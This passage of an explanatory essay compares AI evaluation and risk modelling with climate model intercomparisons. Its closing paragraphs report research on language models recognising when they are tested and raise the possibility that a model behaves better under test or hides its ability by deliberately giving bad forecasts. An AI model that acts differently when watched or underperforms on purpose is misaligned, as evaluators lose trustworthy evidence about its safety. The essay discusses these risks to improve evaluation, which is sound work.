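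The climate precedent is also weaker than it looks. Jackson and colleagues mention Bayesian model averaging, which weights models by their predictive skill. Weather forecasters can measure that skill daily, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, so nobody can tell which model should get more weight. Records of smaller cyberattacks could help, but reports of the damage vary widely and often omit whether the attackers used AI.

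Jackson and colleagues suggest some partial checks, such as varying each input to see whether the conclusion changes, or validating one part of a risk model at a time. They also argue that several models may give different estimates of the expected damage but all show that the same safeguard would reduce it most. A government could then choose that safeguard without knowing the true size of the risk. But as with climate models, agreement is weaker evidence if the models share sources. Analysts already use language models as simulated experts to fill in missing probabilities, which could spread the same mistakes through a whole ensemble.

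### Where the analogy with climate models fails

Physics gives climate scientists an independent check, which allowed them to reject the AI models that cooled the land when the ocean warmed. Most evaluators of general AI lack such a check, because no comparable theory specifies how a language model should behave on an unfamiliar task. Evaluators do have strong checks in a few areas, where they can run a program or have a computer verify a proof. Epoch's results suggest that models also perform better in these areas than on open-ended tasks that need judgement.

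Evaluators can't test a language model under all the relevant conditions, because its tasks are open-ended. AIMIP's organisers could prescribe the ocean temperature and ask every group for the same variables. An evaluator of a language model can only sample from tasks people might think of, and can't say what share of real use the sample represents. Jackson and colleagues warn that many AI risk models may therefore give only a lower limit on the total risk. A lower limit may be enough to compare two safeguards, but not to declare a system safe.

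General AI models also change too quickly for a slow intercomparison. AIMIP took ten months from its first rules to its results. Epoch tested Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra in October 2026, and by mid-November it was testing their successors. Evaluators can automate their tests and keep older models as fixed points of comparison. But Epoch's most informative tests are hard to automate because people have to grade the work.

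Outsiders usually can't repeat the most revealing climate experiments on leading language models either, because the developers keep the weights and training data private. Baxter and colleagues could hold carbon dioxide constant in ACE2 because they had a copy of the model, and Sun and colleagues could remove strong cyclones from FourCastNet's training data and retrain it. Researchers can experiment on open-weight language models instead, but these are less capable. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight models six to seven months behind the best private ones.

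The most basic difference between language models and weather models is that a language model may be able to tell when it is being tested. A weather model receives the same kind of numbers in a test as in daily use, so it cannot distinguish the two. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked language models to separate records of tests from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. A model that recognises a test could behave better than it would in real use, and repeating the test would not reveal this, because the same error would occur every time. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop raised this concern about benchmarks.

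Evaluators can reduce the problem by making tests resemble real work, as Epoch did when it gave each model its own workspace and Google account. Live forecasting is less vulnerable because a model can't learn next month's news by recognising the test. But a model could still hide its ability by deliberately giving bad forecasts, so a low score would be weaker evidence than a high one.
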